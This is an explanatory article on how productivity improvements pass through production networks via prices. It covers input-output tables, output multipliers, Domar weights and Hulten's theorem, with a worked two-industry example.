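# How technological improvement spreads through production networks and drives long-run growth

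## Producers, intermediate goods and the measurement of productivity

A production network is the pattern of purchases among an economy's producers. A bakery buys flour from a mill, the mill buys wheat and electricity, the farm buys diesel and fertiliser, and the power company buys bread for its canteen. If the mill finds a way to get more flour out of the same wheat, its costs fall. Competition will usually push down the price of flour, which lowers the bakery's costs even though the bakery has invented nothing. Producers make such improvements in thousands of places at once, and many of these improvements reach households only through other producers.

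### Why economists credit long-run growth to technology

US real (inflation-adjusted) GDP has grown by an average of 3.1% a year since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Over 79 years, that rate multiplies output more than elevenfold. A rate of 2.6% would have multiplied it by a little under eight, so a difference of half a percentage point, which is hardly noticeable in any one year, becomes large over a lifetime.

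An economy can produce more because more people work, each worker has more equipment, or people have found better ways of using both. Adding workers raises total output but does not by itself raise output per person. Adding equipment per worker does, but with diminishing returns. A machinist's second lathe adds less output than the first, and a growing stock of lathes requires ever more spending on repair and replacement. Better methods have no such built-in limit, which is the main theoretical reason for attributing long-run growth to technology. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (McNerney, Savoie et al., 2018) cites a large literature that treats technological improvement as the main driver of this growth.

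The statistical case rests on growth accounting, which Jan Tinbergen (in 1942) and Robert Solow (in 1957) developed independently. This method subtracts the growth of each input, weighted by its share of total cost, from the growth of output and treats the remainder as productivity growth. The remainder also includes everything left unmeasured. *Measuring Productivity*, a manual the OECD published in 2001, lists economies of scale, changes in how fully firms use their capacity, and measurement error among its components. The method also assumes that firms minimise costs and that markets are competitive, because cost shares show how much each input contributes only under those conditions.

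The remainder can also understate technological improvement. Better technology raises incomes, and people save and invest part of the gain in new machines. The accounts attribute the contribution of these machines to capital, even though people could not have bought them without the better technology. The remainder is therefore a rough measure of technological improvement, and it does not show where the improvement came from.

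McNerney and colleagues note that standard growth models treat technology in the aggregate. In the simplest of these models, a single number multiplies whatever the economy can make from its labour and capital. This is enough for many purposes, but it does not distinguish a 1% improvement in making electricity from a 1% improvement in cutting hair. The two probably have different consequences, because almost every producer buys electricity and almost none buys haircuts. The model relates labour and capital directly to GDP and leaves out sales between producers, so it cannot represent the difference between two countries whose industries are equally inventive but linked differently.

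### Gross output, value added and GDP

An intermediate good is a good or service that one producer buys from another and uses up in making something else. The classification depends on how the buyer uses it, so a bag of flour is an intermediate good when a bakery buys it and a final good when a household does. The accounting services the bakery buys are also intermediate goods. The bakery's oven lasts for years, so statisticians class it as a capital good instead and count its purchase as investment, which is part of final sales.

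The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) explains the accounts using the example of a kayak maker. The firm's revenue from selling kayaks is its gross output, and the fibreglass, rubber, aluminium and energy it uses are its intermediate inputs. Value added is gross output minus intermediate inputs. From it, the firm pays its one employee and its taxes, and keeps the rest as profit. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added over all industries. It also equals the value of final sales, with exports added and imports subtracted, because every sale of an intermediate good enters the accounts once as the seller's revenue and once as the buyer's cost, and the two cancel.

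Gross output does not cancel out purchases of intermediate goods, so it is much larger than GDP. For the third quarter of 2025, BEA (2026) reported US gross output of $53.5 trillion and GDP of $31.1 trillion, both at annual rates, a ratio of about 1.72. The $22.4 trillion difference is what American producers spent on intermediate goods, domestic and imported. These figures have grown since. The gross output of private industries alone was $50.1 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Output by Industry* (2026).

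Gross output depends on where the statistician draws the line around a producer. If the mill buys the bakery and stops recording its flour deliveries as sales, gross output falls even though people eat as much bread as before. The OECD manual notes that the total is larger when deliveries between establishments are counted than when only deliveries between firms are. Gross output also depends on how resold goods are counted. BEA measures the gross output of retailers and wholesalers as their sales less the cost of the goods they resell. If it counted their full sales, the ratio of 1.72 would be higher, but GDP would be the same. Comparing gross output between two countries therefore means little unless both follow the same conventions.

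### Who buys from whom: the input-output table

An input-output table records sales between industries. Each row shows where one industry's output goes, and each column shows what one industry buys. François Quesnay drew up a cruder version in eighteenth-century France, but Wassily Leontief was the first to set out a national economy as a matrix, and he received the Nobel Prize in economics for the work. He wanted to know how much every industry must produce to deliver a given basket of final goods, including indirect needs such as the coal used to make steel for coal mines. The matrix that adds up all the direct and indirect needs is called the Leontief inverse. National statistical offices compile input-output tables from firms' reports of their sales, payrolls and purchases, and use them, among other things, to measure GDP accurately.

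A table with two industries is enough to show how their sales and costs are related. The example economy has no foreign trade, government, capital goods or profits, so each industry's revenue equals its costs. The finished-goods industry sells 100, of which 90 goes to households and 10 to the materials industry (for example, work gloves and packaging). It spends 50 on materials and 50 on labour. The materials industry sells all its output, worth 50, to the finished-goods industry, and spends 10 on finished goods and 40 on labour.

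| Seller | Sales to finished-goods industry | Sales to materials industry | Sales to households | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished-goods industry | 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Materials industry | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Labour | 50 | 40 | – | 90 |
| **Buyer's total spending** | **100** | **50** | **90** | |

Gross output is the total sales of the two industries, 100 + 50 = 150. Subtracting sales of intermediate goods, 50 + 10 = 60, leaves a GDP of 90. The other two ways of measuring GDP give the same figure. Households buy final goods worth 90, and the two industries add value of 50 and 40, all of which they pay out as wages. The ratio of gross output to GDP is 150/90, or about 1.67, which is close to the US ratio.

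To get from the table to the input coefficients, divide each purchase by the buyer's total spending. The coefficient a_ji is the share of industry i's spending that goes on good j, so the supplier comes first in the subscript and the buyer second. With F for finished goods and M for materials:

- a_MF = 50/100 = 0.5, the share of the finished-goods industry's spending that goes on materials;
- a_FM = 10/50 = 0.2, the share of the materials industry's spending that goes on finished goods.

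The rest of each industry's spending goes on labour, a share of 0.5 in finished goods and 0.8 in materials. The matrix A holds the coefficients, with one column for each buyer. Because the coefficients are shares of spending, not physical quantities, they can change when prices change, even if no producer changes its physical mix of inputs. The direction of the links is more stable. McNerney and colleagues point out that a maker of fabricated metal parts will largely continue to supply the carmaker, rather than the reverse.

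Even this tiny economy contains a loop, because finished goods and materials are each used to make the other. The supply chain therefore has no first link from which to count forward.

### Two measures of productivity growth

An industry's productivity grows when the industry gets more output from the same inputs. Measured productivity growth therefore depends on what counts as output and what counts as input.

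The gross-output measure counts everything the industry sells as output, and counts intermediate goods among the inputs beside labour and capital. If q, m and l are the yearly growth rates of an industry's output, its intermediate goods and its labour, and s_M and s_L are the shares of its costs that go on the latter two, then in an economy without capital

γ = q − s_M·m − s_L·l.

McNerney and colleagues express the same quantity in terms of falling input use, as the average rate at which the industry cuts each input per unit of output, weighted by cost share. If the finished-goods industry learns to use 2% less material per unit and as much labour as before, its productivity growth is 0.5 × 2% = 1%. If the materials industry learns to use 2% less labour per unit, its productivity growth is 0.8 × 2% = 1.6%.

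The value-added measure subtracts intermediate goods from output instead of counting them as inputs. If the finished-goods industry produces 1% more from unchanged inputs, its output at constant prices rises from 100 to 101. Its materials still cost 50, so its value added rises from 50 to 51, a gain of 2% from the same amount of labour. A 1% improvement in the materials industry raises its output from 50 to 50.5 and its value added from 40 to 40.5, a gain of 1.25%. In general, value-added productivity growth equals gross-output productivity growth divided by the share of value added in gross output. The same improvement is a larger percentage of value added than of gross output, and the difference is greater the more an industry buys from others.

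In real industries the gap can be wide. The OECD manual reports that productivity in Finnish machinery and equipment grew by 2.7% a year on gross output and 7.8% on value added between 1990 and 1998. Value added made up only 37% of the industry's gross output. Productivity growth also sped up more on the value-added measure, rising from 5.7% in the first half of the period to 9.8% in the second, compared with a rise from 2.1% to 3.3% on gross output. Part of the value-added increase came from the industry buying in more of what it used, which lowered the share of value added from 38.9% to 33.4%. Had the share stayed at 38.9%, 3.3% growth on gross output would have translated into about 8.5% on value added.

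Output per hour of work, the most common productivity measure, can be even more misleading when firms outsource. In a hypothetical example in the same manual, an industry cuts its hours from 10 to 7, buys 19% more intermediate goods instead, and produces about 1% less. Its gross output per hour rises by 35% (in logarithmic terms), but its productivity grows by only 3.3% when all inputs are counted.

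Economists have argued at length over which measure is better. The gross-output measure records an invention correctly if it makes all inputs go further, including materials, while the value-added measure does so if it makes only labour and capital go further. According to the OECD manual, empirical work has generally not supported the idea that technology acts on labour and capital alone, though tests have not always supported the assumption that it acts on all inputs either. On balance, this evidence favours gross output as a measure of technical change, so "productivity growth", or γ, refers here to the gross-output measure unless stated otherwise. Published statistics, including the OECD's own productivity database, often use value-added figures, which are easier to compile. These industry figures have to be converted before they can be compared with gross-output ones.

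The value-added measure is convenient because industry figures average into a national one, which gross-output figures do not. *The OECD Productivity Manual* (Schreyer 2001) illustrates the problem with a leather factory that sells only to a shoe factory. Each raises its gross-output productivity by 1%, so the average gain is 1%. But if the two are treated as a single producer of shoes, its productivity rises by more than 1%, because the same hides and labour yield more leather, and the same leather and labour yield more shoes. The combined gain is between 1% and 2%, and is larger when leather makes up more of the shoe factory's costs. For a whole economy, the manual mentions 1.5% as a possible result of a 1% improvement in every industry.

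Suppose the finished-goods industry and the materials industry each improve by 1% a year. Households can then buy more than 1% more finished goods each year with the same amount of work. How much more may depend on how much the finished-goods industry spends on materials and whether the materials industry buys finished goods in return. The same question applies to real economies, where dozens of industries improve at different speeds. When each industry improves a little, how much does the economy gain, and does the pattern of links between industries matter?

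## How one producer's improvement lowers prices along the supply chain

An improvement in one industry reaches others through prices. For example, cheaper flour from a mill lowers a bakery's costs. The total fall in prices depends on how much the industries spend on one another's goods, and can be calculated with a single equation.

### From unit cost to the price equation

Suppose that one unit of industry i's good takes φ_ij units of each good j and ℓ_i hours of labour. If p_j is the price of good j and w the hourly wage, *How production networks amplify economic growth* sets the price of good i equal to what its inputs cost:

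p_i = Σ_j φ_ij p_j + ℓ_i w.

Each term on the right can change because the industry uses a different quantity of the input per unit of output, or because the input's own price changes. The percentage change in the total is the average of these percentage changes, with cost shares as weights. The changes in quantities average out to −γ_i, because productivity growth is the average rate at which an industry cuts its inputs per unit of output. That leaves the changes in input prices:

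growth of p_i = −γ_i + Σ_j a_ji × (growth of p_j) + (labour share) × (growth of w).

The last step is to measure all prices relative to wages, by subtracting the growth of w from both sides. The cost shares add up to one, so on the right this amounts to subtracting wage growth from the growth of every input price, including the price of labour itself. The labour term becomes zero, and with r for the rate of change of a price relative to wages,

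r_i = −γ_i + Σ_j a_ji r_j.

Relative to wages, a good's price therefore falls by the industry's own productivity growth plus the average fall in the prices of its inputs. That average, which includes labour as an input whose relative price never changes, is the industry's inherited improvement. When a good's price falls 2% relative to wages, an hour's pay buys about 2% more of it.

The equation depends on competition and constant returns to scale. Under competition, industries take prices as given and earn nothing above their costs, so they pass any saving on to buyers. The equation fails if an industry keeps part of the saving by raising its percentage markup, but it still holds if the markup stays at the same percentage of cost. Under constant returns, unit cost is the same at any level of output, so an increase in demand alone cannot change the price. McNerney and colleagues also assume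 that prices adjust immediately.

The analysis does not require a particular formula for how producers combine inputs or for what households like. If steel becomes more expensive, producers may well use more aluminium instead, which changes the quantities φ without any improvement in technology. But a producer who minimises costs has already chosen a mix of inputs where a small substitution would save nothing, so for small price changes such substitution has almost no effect on γ.

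### Following an improvement through the example economy

In the two-industry economy, the finished-goods industry spends half its budget on materials, and the materials industry spends a fifth of its budget on finished goods such as gloves and packaging. Productivity grows by 3% a year in materials and stays constant in finished goods. The table shows how the yearly price falls pass from one industry to the other and back.

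| Source of the price fall | Materials (%) | Finished goods (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Materials industry's own improvement | 3.00 | – |
| Finished-goods industry buys cheaper materials | – | 1.50 |
| Materials industry buys cheaper finished goods | 0.30 | – |
| Materials are cheaper still | – | 0.15 |
| Finished goods are cheaper still | 0.03 | – |
| All later rounds | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| **Total** | **3.33** | **1.67** |

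Each trip around the loop multiplies the effect by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the effects form a geometric series that sums to 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11. The materials industry improves by 3% a year, but its price falls by 3.33% a year because its improvement also makes the gloves and packaging it buys cheaper.

With dozens of industries there are too many loops to follow by hand, but the same series can be written with matrices. Swapping the rows and columns of A gives its transpose, Aᵀ, which has a row for each buyer. Multiplying the list of productivity growth rates **γ** by Aᵀ gives the price falls that industries inherit from their direct suppliers, multiplying by Aᵀ again gives those from their suppliers' suppliers, and so on:

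**r** = −(**γ** + Aᵀ**γ** + (Aᵀ)²**γ** + …) = −(I − Aᵀ)⁻¹**γ**.

The matrix (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ is the transpose of the Leontief inverse, (I − A)⁻¹, which here adds up improvements instead of input needs. For the example, the result is

r_F = −(1.111 γ_F + 0.556 γ_M)

r_M = −(0.222 γ_F + 1.111 γ_M).

Setting γ_M = 3% and γ_F = 0 gives the totals in the table. If instead both industries improve by 1% a year, finished-goods prices fall by 1.111 + 0.556 = 1.67% and materials prices by 0.222 + 1.111 = 1.33%. Finished-goods prices fall by 1.67% in both cases only because of the numbers chosen for the example. Finished goods get cheaper faster than materials even when both industries improve at the same rate, because the finished-goods industry spends a larger share of its budget on inputs that are getting cheaper.

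### The output multiplier, or chain length

When every industry improves by 1% a year, the percentage by which an industry's price falls is its output multiplier, ℒ_i. Setting every γ to 1% in the price equation gives the recursive form,

ℒ_i = 1 + Σ_j a_ji ℒ_j.

An industry that buys only labour has an output multiplier of 1. Any other industry has 1 plus the average multiplier of its inputs, with labour counting as zero. In the example, ℒ_F = 1 + 0.5 ℒ_M and ℒ_M = 1 + 0.2 ℒ_F, so ℒ_F ≈ 1.67 and ℒ_M ≈ 1.33. In matrix form, **ℒ** = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹**1**, where **1** is a list of ones, so each industry's multiplier is the sum of its column in the Leontief inverse.

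The multiplier is also the average number of steps that a dollar of household spending on finished goods takes before it returns to a household as wages, counting each industry that receives it as one step. The finished-goods industry pays half its revenue as wages, so 50% of the money takes one step. The other half goes to the materials industry, which pays four fifths of its revenue as wages, so 40% takes two steps. Another 5% takes three steps, 4% takes four, and the remaining 1% takes longer. The average is 1.67 steps. McNerney and colleagues therefore call the multiplier the length of a production chain.

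Ecologists use a measure of the same form, called trophic level. In a simple food chain, grass has a trophic level of 1, zebras 2 and lions 3. Most animals eat from several levels, so one formula defines a species' level as 1 plus the average level of what it eats, weighted by each food's share of its diet. In the 2018 version of their paper, McNerney and colleagues compare household labour to the sunlight at the base of a food web. An industry that pays only for labour corresponds to grass, and one that buys mostly highly processed goods is closer to a lion.

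Economists have long used output multipliers to predict the effects of government spending. If the government orders another dollar's worth of finished goods, the example economy's gross output rises by $1.67, because the finished-goods industry orders more materials and the materials industry orders more gloves. Cost savings travel along the same chains in the opposite direction, from suppliers to buyers.

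Manufacturing industries generally have longer chains than services, which spend more of their budgets on labour. The 2018 version gives average output multipliers across 40 countries from 1995 to 2009 of 3.63 for transport equipment, 3.60 for chemicals, 2.43 for retail trade, 2.29 for health and social work, and 2.17 for public administration. If every industry improved by 1% a year, transport equipment would get cheaper by about 3.6% a year and public administration by about 2.2%. Actual prices tended to fall faster in industries with higher multipliers. Chain length within an industry can also differ between countries. American farms depended heavily on machinery and other purchased inputs and had a multiplier comparable to that of manufacturing, while Chinese farms used more labour and had a comparatively low one.

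These multipliers are well above those in the example partly because McNerney and colleagues count only labour income as payment to households, leaving out profits and other income from capital. An industry might spend 50 on intermediate goods, pay 30 in wages and leave 20 for the owners of its capital. Intermediate goods then make up 50% of the total if the owners' income counts as a cost, and 62.5% if it does not. Leaving it out makes every chain longer. McNerney and colleagues calculated the multipliers both ways and found qualitatively similar results, so the ranking of industries is probably more reliable than the levels.

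### How much improvement industries inherit

McNerney and colleagues used the World Input-Output Database, which records sales among 35 industries in each of 40 countries, together about 88% of world GDP. They treated the world as one economy of 1,400 industries and split each industry's price change between 1995 and 2009 into the two parts of the price equation, cheaper inputs and the industry's own productivity growth. On average, cheaper inputs lowered prices relative to wages by 1.65% a year, and industries' own productivity growth lowered them by 1.06% a year. Cheaper inputs contributed more in 64% of industries. The price of Chinese electrical and optical equipment fell by about 10% a year, among the fastest rates anywhere, and cheaper inputs accounted for 6.2 percentage points of that.

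Industries differed more in their own productivity growth than in the gains they inherited from suppliers. Their own growth was also more closely correlated with the total price change (0.92, against 0.71 for the inherited gains). Suppliers account for most of the typical price fall, but when an industry's price falls unusually fast, the main reason is most likely its own improvement.

The split cannot confirm the price equation, because McNerney and colleagues had no separate measure of productivity. They subtracted the average change in an industry's input prices from the change in its own price and attributed the difference to the industry's own improvement. That difference would misstate the improvement if the industry's profit margin shrank or statisticians missed a gain in the quality of its goods.

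Industries that spend much of their budgets on intermediate goods can be expected to inherit much of their price declines from suppliers. If all prices fell at the same rate, the inherited share of each industry's price decline would equal the share of its budget spent on intermediate goods. The measured averages imply an inherited share of 1.65/2.71, or 61%, roughly what one would expect if industries spent about three fifths of their budgets on these goods. Leaving out capital income raises this share, so whether industries inherit more than half may depend on that choice, but they inherit a large part either way.

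A better test would predict prices that did not go into the productivity estimates. The 2018 version attempts this by dividing the years into three periods, projecting productivity growth in the last period from the first two, and using the Leontief inverse to turn that projection into predicted price changes. The predicted and actual changes were clearly correlated, though the actual changes were larger than predicted until the projection allowed for faster productivity growth in industries with longer chains. Part of the correlation may mean only that goods that were already getting cheaper continued to do so, because the productivity estimates for the second period came from that period's prices, and running them back through nearly the same matrix returns nearly the same price changes.

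The test of how prices move together provides stronger evidence. If industries improve independently, the prices of two industries should move together only to the extent that the industries supply each other or share suppliers. The 2018 version compares this prediction with data for about 950,000 pairs of industries and finds a slope of 1.14, where 1 would be exact agreement. Events that affect many industries at once, such as a recession, could also produce some of this co-movement. *Propagation of shocks in an input-output economy* (2023) tests a version of the model in which firms change their prices only occasionally, and finds that industry prices responded to shocks about as much as the input-output links predicted.

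### Why improvements reach buyers more than suppliers

In the price equation, an industry's price depends on the prices of its inputs but not on its customers' prices, so an improvement lowers prices only for the improving industry's direct and indirect customers. It may still change how much the industry's suppliers sell. If the materials industry needs less packaging per tonne but sells more tonnes, the packaging maker could gain or lose orders.

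Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2015), in *Networks and the Macroeconomy*, showed that the two effects cancel if producers and households always spend fixed shares of their budgets on each good, which economists call Cobb-Douglas behaviour. If materials become 3% cheaper, buyers take about 3% more and spend the same amount, so the materials industry earns the same revenue and places the same orders with its suppliers. A change in demand, by contrast, affects an industry's suppliers but not its customers, provided there are constant returns. For example, a government order for ships raises the shipyards' purchases of steel but does not change the price of ships.

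To test both predictions, Acemoglu and colleagues used yearly data on nearly 400 US manufacturing industries from 1991 to 2009, a total of 6,560 observations. They used input-output links from the early 1990s and the Leontief inverse to calculate how strongly shocks to each industry's suppliers and to its customers should affect it. They then related growth in the industry's value added to these two figures and to its own shocks.

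Productivity shocks spread mainly from suppliers to buyers. When productivity growth was one standard deviation higher among an industry's suppliers, the industry's value added grew about 6.0 percentage points faster the following year (standard error 2.0). With a similar rise among its customers, it grew 2.4 points faster (standard error 1.1). The standard errors leave some doubt about the size of the gap, but a second measure of technical progress, US patents taken out by foreign inventors, supports the difference. An increase in these patents in one industry had a strong effect on its buyers but no sizeable effect on its suppliers.

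Demand shocks spread in the opposite direction, from buyers to suppliers, as predicted. A one-standard-deviation rise in Chinese imports reduced value-added growth by 3.4% in the industry that faced the competition, and a rise of the same size among an industry's customers reduced that industry's growth by 7.6%. The effect on industries that bought from the affected industry was statistically insignificant. To separate the effect of imports from other causes of an industry's decline, Acemoglu and colleagues used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries. Changes in federal spending affected the suppliers of industries that sold to the government three to five times as strongly as those industries themselves.

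The evidence on demand is firmer than the evidence on productivity, because Acemoglu and colleagues had no comparable way of isolating productivity growth from other influences. For example, a firm that runs its machines at full capacity in a boom appears more productive than it is. The productivity results also depend on how persistent industry growth is assumed to be. In theory, an industry's own improvement should matter as much as an equally weighted improvement among its suppliers. The value-added data contradicted this prediction, because the effect of the industry's own productivity shock was small and imprecisely estimated. The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, and it covers yearly fluctuations in manufacturing, not decades of growth in a whole economy.

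Price changes do not always affect buyers strongly, however. Silva, Caraiani and colleagues (2023), in *Commodity networks*, studied small economies that trade commodities at world prices. Changes in these prices had strong effects on the output of industries that supply commodity producers but only weak effects on industries that use commodities. A higher world price of copper makes it worthwhile to mine more copper, so it affects the mine's suppliers much like a rise in demand. The price equation describes what happens when a price falls because production has improved, not because the world price has fallen.

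### How many rounds matter, and how long they take

The effect of an improvement shrinks with each round because every industry along the way spends part of its budget on labour. American producers spend about 42% of gross output on intermediate goods. If every industry spent that share and improved at the same rate, 58% of the fall in an industry's price would come from its own improvement, and 97% would come from its own improvement plus the savings passed on through three rounds of suppliers. If the share were 70%, it would take nine rounds to reach 97%.

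Mandel and Veetil (2026), in *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, prove a general limit of this kind for a model in which firms spend all their revenue on one another's goods. The effects die out in this model because returns to scale are decreasing. If doubling all inputs multiplies output by 2^ς, with ς below 1, the effect after k rounds has a weight of ς^k. Counting only the first L terms, including the direct effect, therefore leaves out at most ς^L/(1 − ς) times the largest shock. The same bound applies to the price equation, with ς as the largest share that any industry spends on intermediate goods.

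In practice, the rounds also take time because firms have stocks to use up, contracts to honour and equipment designed for particular inputs. *A Dynamic Model of Input–Output Networks* includes a cost of changing inputs and finds that temporary shocks to industries at the far end of long supply chains do more damage than those industries' sales suggest. An earlier version, *Dynamical Structure and Spectral Properties of Input-Output Networks*, attributes this to slower recovery through indirect links.

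Delay can also weaken the effect of shocks on the whole economy. In Mandel and Veetil's model, new shocks arrive while older ones are still passing from firm to firm, and good and bad shocks partly cancel. When they simulated the model on a reconstructed network of US firms, output fluctuated about a tenth as much as it would have if each shock had finished spreading before the next arrived.

Steady technological improvement does not cancel in this way, because each year's gain adds to the last. Suppose price changes in the example economy take a year to pass from one industry to the other, and materials start to improve by 3% a year. Finished-goods prices do not fall in the first year. They fall by 1.5% in each of the next two years and by 1.65% in the fourth. The annual decline then approaches the 1.67% that the price equation gives when prices adjust at once.

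## How industry improvements add up to economic growth

Households in the example economy spend all their wages on finished goods. If these get 1.67% cheaper relative to wages each year, GDP grows by about 1.67% a year as long as people work the same number of hours. In an economy with many final goods, real GDP per hour of work grows at the average rate at which these goods get cheaper relative to wages. The average gives each good a weight θ_i, its share of GDP:

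g = −Σ_i θ_i r_i.

For the example, inserting the price equation gives

g = 1.111 γ_F + 0.556 γ_M.

If only the materials industry improves, by 3% a year, growth is 0.556 × 3% = 1.67%. If both industries improve by 1% a year, growth is 1.111% + 0.556%, which is again 1.67%.

### Domar weights and Hulten's theorem

These two weights came from the Leontief inverse, but dividing each industry's sales in the table by GDP gives the same weights, 100/90 = 1.111 for finished goods and 50/90 = 0.556 for materials.

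The economist Evsey Domar proposed in 1961 that statisticians use these ratios, which economists now call Domar weights, to add up the productivity growth of industries. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that the procedure is correct under fairly general conditions. According to Hulten's theorem, a small productivity gain in one industry of an efficient economy raises aggregate output by the gain times the industry's Domar weight. With S_i for the sales of industry i,

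g = Σ_i (S_i / GDP) γ_i.

This is the growth an economy achieves with unchanged amounts of labour and capital. Growth from additional workers or machines is added to it.

An industry's Domar weight depends on its total sales, including sales to other producers. The materials industry has a weight of 0.56 even though households buy nothing from it. Weighting industries only by their sales to households would make an improvement in materials appear to contribute nothing to growth.

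### Why the weights add up to more than one

The two weights in the example add up to 1.67, and those of the United States to about 1.72. The example's total exceeds 1 because the 50 that the finished-goods industry spends on materials is part of both industries' sales. Counting it twice would be a mistake when measuring GDP, but Domar weights measure how much each industry can save, and there are two separate ways to save on materials. The finished-goods industry can use less material per unit, and the materials industry can use less labour to make that material.

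Suppose households keep buying the same goods, and each industry learns to produce its output with 1% less of every input. All costs in this economy are ultimately wages, so saving inputs worth 1 frees labour worth 1. The finished-goods industry saves 1% of its costs of 100, which frees labour worth 1, half of it in the industry itself and half along the chain that supplies its materials. The materials industry saves 1% of its costs of 50, which frees labour worth 0.5. Together they free labour worth 1.5 out of a total of 90, or 1.67%. Households can have the same goods for 1.67% less work, or about 1.67% more goods for the same work.

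Hulten explains the same effect in terms of output. An industry that becomes more efficient produces more, and some of the extra output goes to other industries as intermediate goods. Those industries can then produce more, and some of their extra output also goes to other producers.

Using value-added productivity gives the same total with weights that add up to one. A 1% improvement in gross-output productivity is a 2% improvement in value-added productivity in finished goods and a 1.25% improvement in materials. The two industries' shares of total value added are 50/90 and 40/90, so the weighted average is 0.556 × 2% + 0.444 × 1.25% = 1.67%. The intermediate goods now raise the productivity figures instead of the weights.

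Hulten also derived the total from industries' "effective rates of productivity change." An industry's effective rate is how much improvements anywhere in the economy add to the growth of its sales to final buyers. He compared it to the burden of a tax, which can differ from the legal rate once prices have adjusted. The average effective rate, weighted by shares of final sales, equals the Domar-weighted sum of industries' own productivity growth. In the example, finished goods have an effective rate of 1.67% and make up all final sales, so the average is 1.67%.

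### The envelope argument and its conditions

Sales are enough to calculate the effect of an improvement that passes through a whole network. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) gives a short proof. In the proof, a planner distributes labour and intermediate goods among industries to make final output, Y, as large as possible. Industry i produces y_i = A_i F_i(inputs), where A_i is its productivity, and the economy cannot use more of a good than it produces. A competitive economy without distortions reaches the same outcome as the planner, and the price p_i equals the value that one more unit of good i would add to final output.

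Now let A_i rise by 1%. If every industry keeps its old inputs, the economy has 1% more of good i, worth 1% of the industry's sales. People will then want to move some labour and materials to other uses. However, the planner had already placed them where they were most valuable, so the last hour of labour added as much value in one industry as in any other. Moving a few hours therefore gains almost nothing. The gain from such moves is roughly proportional to the square of the improvement, so for a 1% improvement it is usually about a hundredth of a percent or less. Ignoring it leaves

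change in Y = p_i y_i × (percentage change in A_i).

Dividing an industry's sales, p_i y_i, by GDP gives its Domar weight. The proof uses what economists call an envelope argument. When people have already made the best choice, a small change in their circumstances affects the result directly, but their adjustments to it make almost no further difference. The proof does not use any information about which industries buy from which.

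This argument requires efficiency. If markups or taxes make an hour of labour more valuable in one industry than in another, moving labour between them changes output, and sales no longer give the right weights. Hulten assumed competitive markets and constant returns to scale. Ho, Lashkari and Sarte (2026), in *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?*, show that with constant returns, sales give the right weights as long as production is efficient, regardless of what households want or how well they spend their money.

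The improvement must also be small. A large one can change an industry's sales and therefore its Domar weight, especially when buyers cannot easily replace one input with another. The weights stay constant only in special cases, such as Cobb-Douglas, where budget shares are fixed. Baqaee and Farhi note that the theorem is then exact for improvements of any size, measured in logarithms.

Yearly changes are usually small enough to meet this condition, because productivity in most industries changes by only a few percent a year. Statisticians can therefore measure long-run growth by applying the theorem to each year with that year's weights and adding up the results. This works well for explaining past growth. Forecasting growth over several decades is harder, because it requires knowing how the weights will change.

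### Average productivity growth times average chain length

*How production networks amplify economic growth* rewrites Hulten's sum as a product. If O is gross output, multiplying and dividing by O gives

Σ_i (S_i / GDP) γ_i = (O / GDP) × Σ_i (S_i / O) γ_i.

The second factor on the right is the economy's average productivity growth, γ̃, with each industry weighted by its share of gross output. This explains why the two scenarios in the example lead to the same growth rate. The materials industry accounts for 50 of the 150 in gross output, so a 3% improvement there raises average productivity by 1%, just as a 1% improvement in both industries does.

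The first factor, gross output divided by GDP, equals the average output multiplier, 𝓛̄ = Σ_i θ_i 𝓛_i. This is because each dollar that households spend passes through 𝓛̄ industries on average before it returns to a household as wages, and each of those industries records it as revenue. The total revenue of all industries is therefore 𝓛̄ times household spending. In the example, households buy only finished goods, which have a multiplier of 1.67, and gross output divided by GDP is also 150/90 = 1.67.

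The ecologist J. T. Finn published an equivalent result in 1976. He added up the energy that every part of an ecosystem receives, whether from outside or from other parts, and showed that this total divided by the energy entering from outside equals the average path length of energy through the ecosystem. Fally (2012), in *Production Staging*, derived the result for production chains. Combining it with Hulten's theorem gives McNerney and colleagues' growth formula:

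g = γ̃ × 𝓛̄, where 𝓛̄ = O / GDP.

For example, if average productivity grows by 1% a year, an economy with an average chain length of 1.5 grows by 1.5% a year, and one with an average chain length of 2 grows by 2%.

The multiplier equals gross output divided by GDP exactly only if the economy has no foreign trade and the accounting is consistent. McNerney and colleagues put the US multiplier at about 2.5, well above the ratio of 1.72, in large part because they leave out capital income. This omission also lowers measured productivity growth, because more of each price fall is then counted as passed on from suppliers. In a closed economy the higher multiplier and slower productivity growth cancel out, because their product always equals the average fall in the prices of final goods relative to wages.

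The simplest case is an economy that makes a single good. Suppose farmers grow only corn, and a share s of their costs goes on corn that they use as seed. The output multiplier is then 1 plus s times itself, so

𝓛 = 1 + s𝓛, or 𝓛 = 1/(1 − s).

If farmers learn to get 1% more corn from the same seed and labour, they can sow 1% more seed the next time, which raises the harvest by another s%, where s is seed's share of the value of output. Sowing more seed from that increase adds s² percent, and so on. The total increase is 1 + s + s² + … percent, which equals 1/(1 − s). Intermediate goods make up 42% of American gross output, which gives a multiplier of 1.72. Baqaee and Farhi credit a version of this multiplier to the economist Charles Jones, who used it in a simple growth model in 2011.

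If we merge the two industries in the example into one, the merged industry sells 150 and buys 60 of that itself. So s = 60/150 = 0.4 and the multiplier is 1/0.6 = 1.67, the same as before.

### Does the network explain anything?

Economies with the same ratio of gross output to GDP have the same multiplier, however different their networks are, so an economy with one good can amplify improvements as much as a network does. Baqaee and Farhi call Hulten's theorem "something of a bugbear" for research on production networks because it seems to make those networks irrelevant to the economy as a whole.

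Suppose the materials industry no longer buys gloves and packaging. It now spends 60 on labour and sells materials worth 60 to the finished-goods industry, which spends another 30 on labour and sells 90 to households. The loop has disappeared, but gross output is still 150 and GDP is still 90.

| | With the loop | Without the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of finished goods | 100 | 90 |
| Sales of materials | 50 | 60 |
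| Gross output / GDP | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| **If both industries improve by 1%:** | | |
| GDP growth | 1.67% | 1.67% |
| Fall in price of finished goods | 1.67% | 1.67% |
| Fall in price of materials | 1.33% | 1.00% |
| **If only materials improve by 1%:** | | |
| GDP growth | 0.56% | 0.67% |

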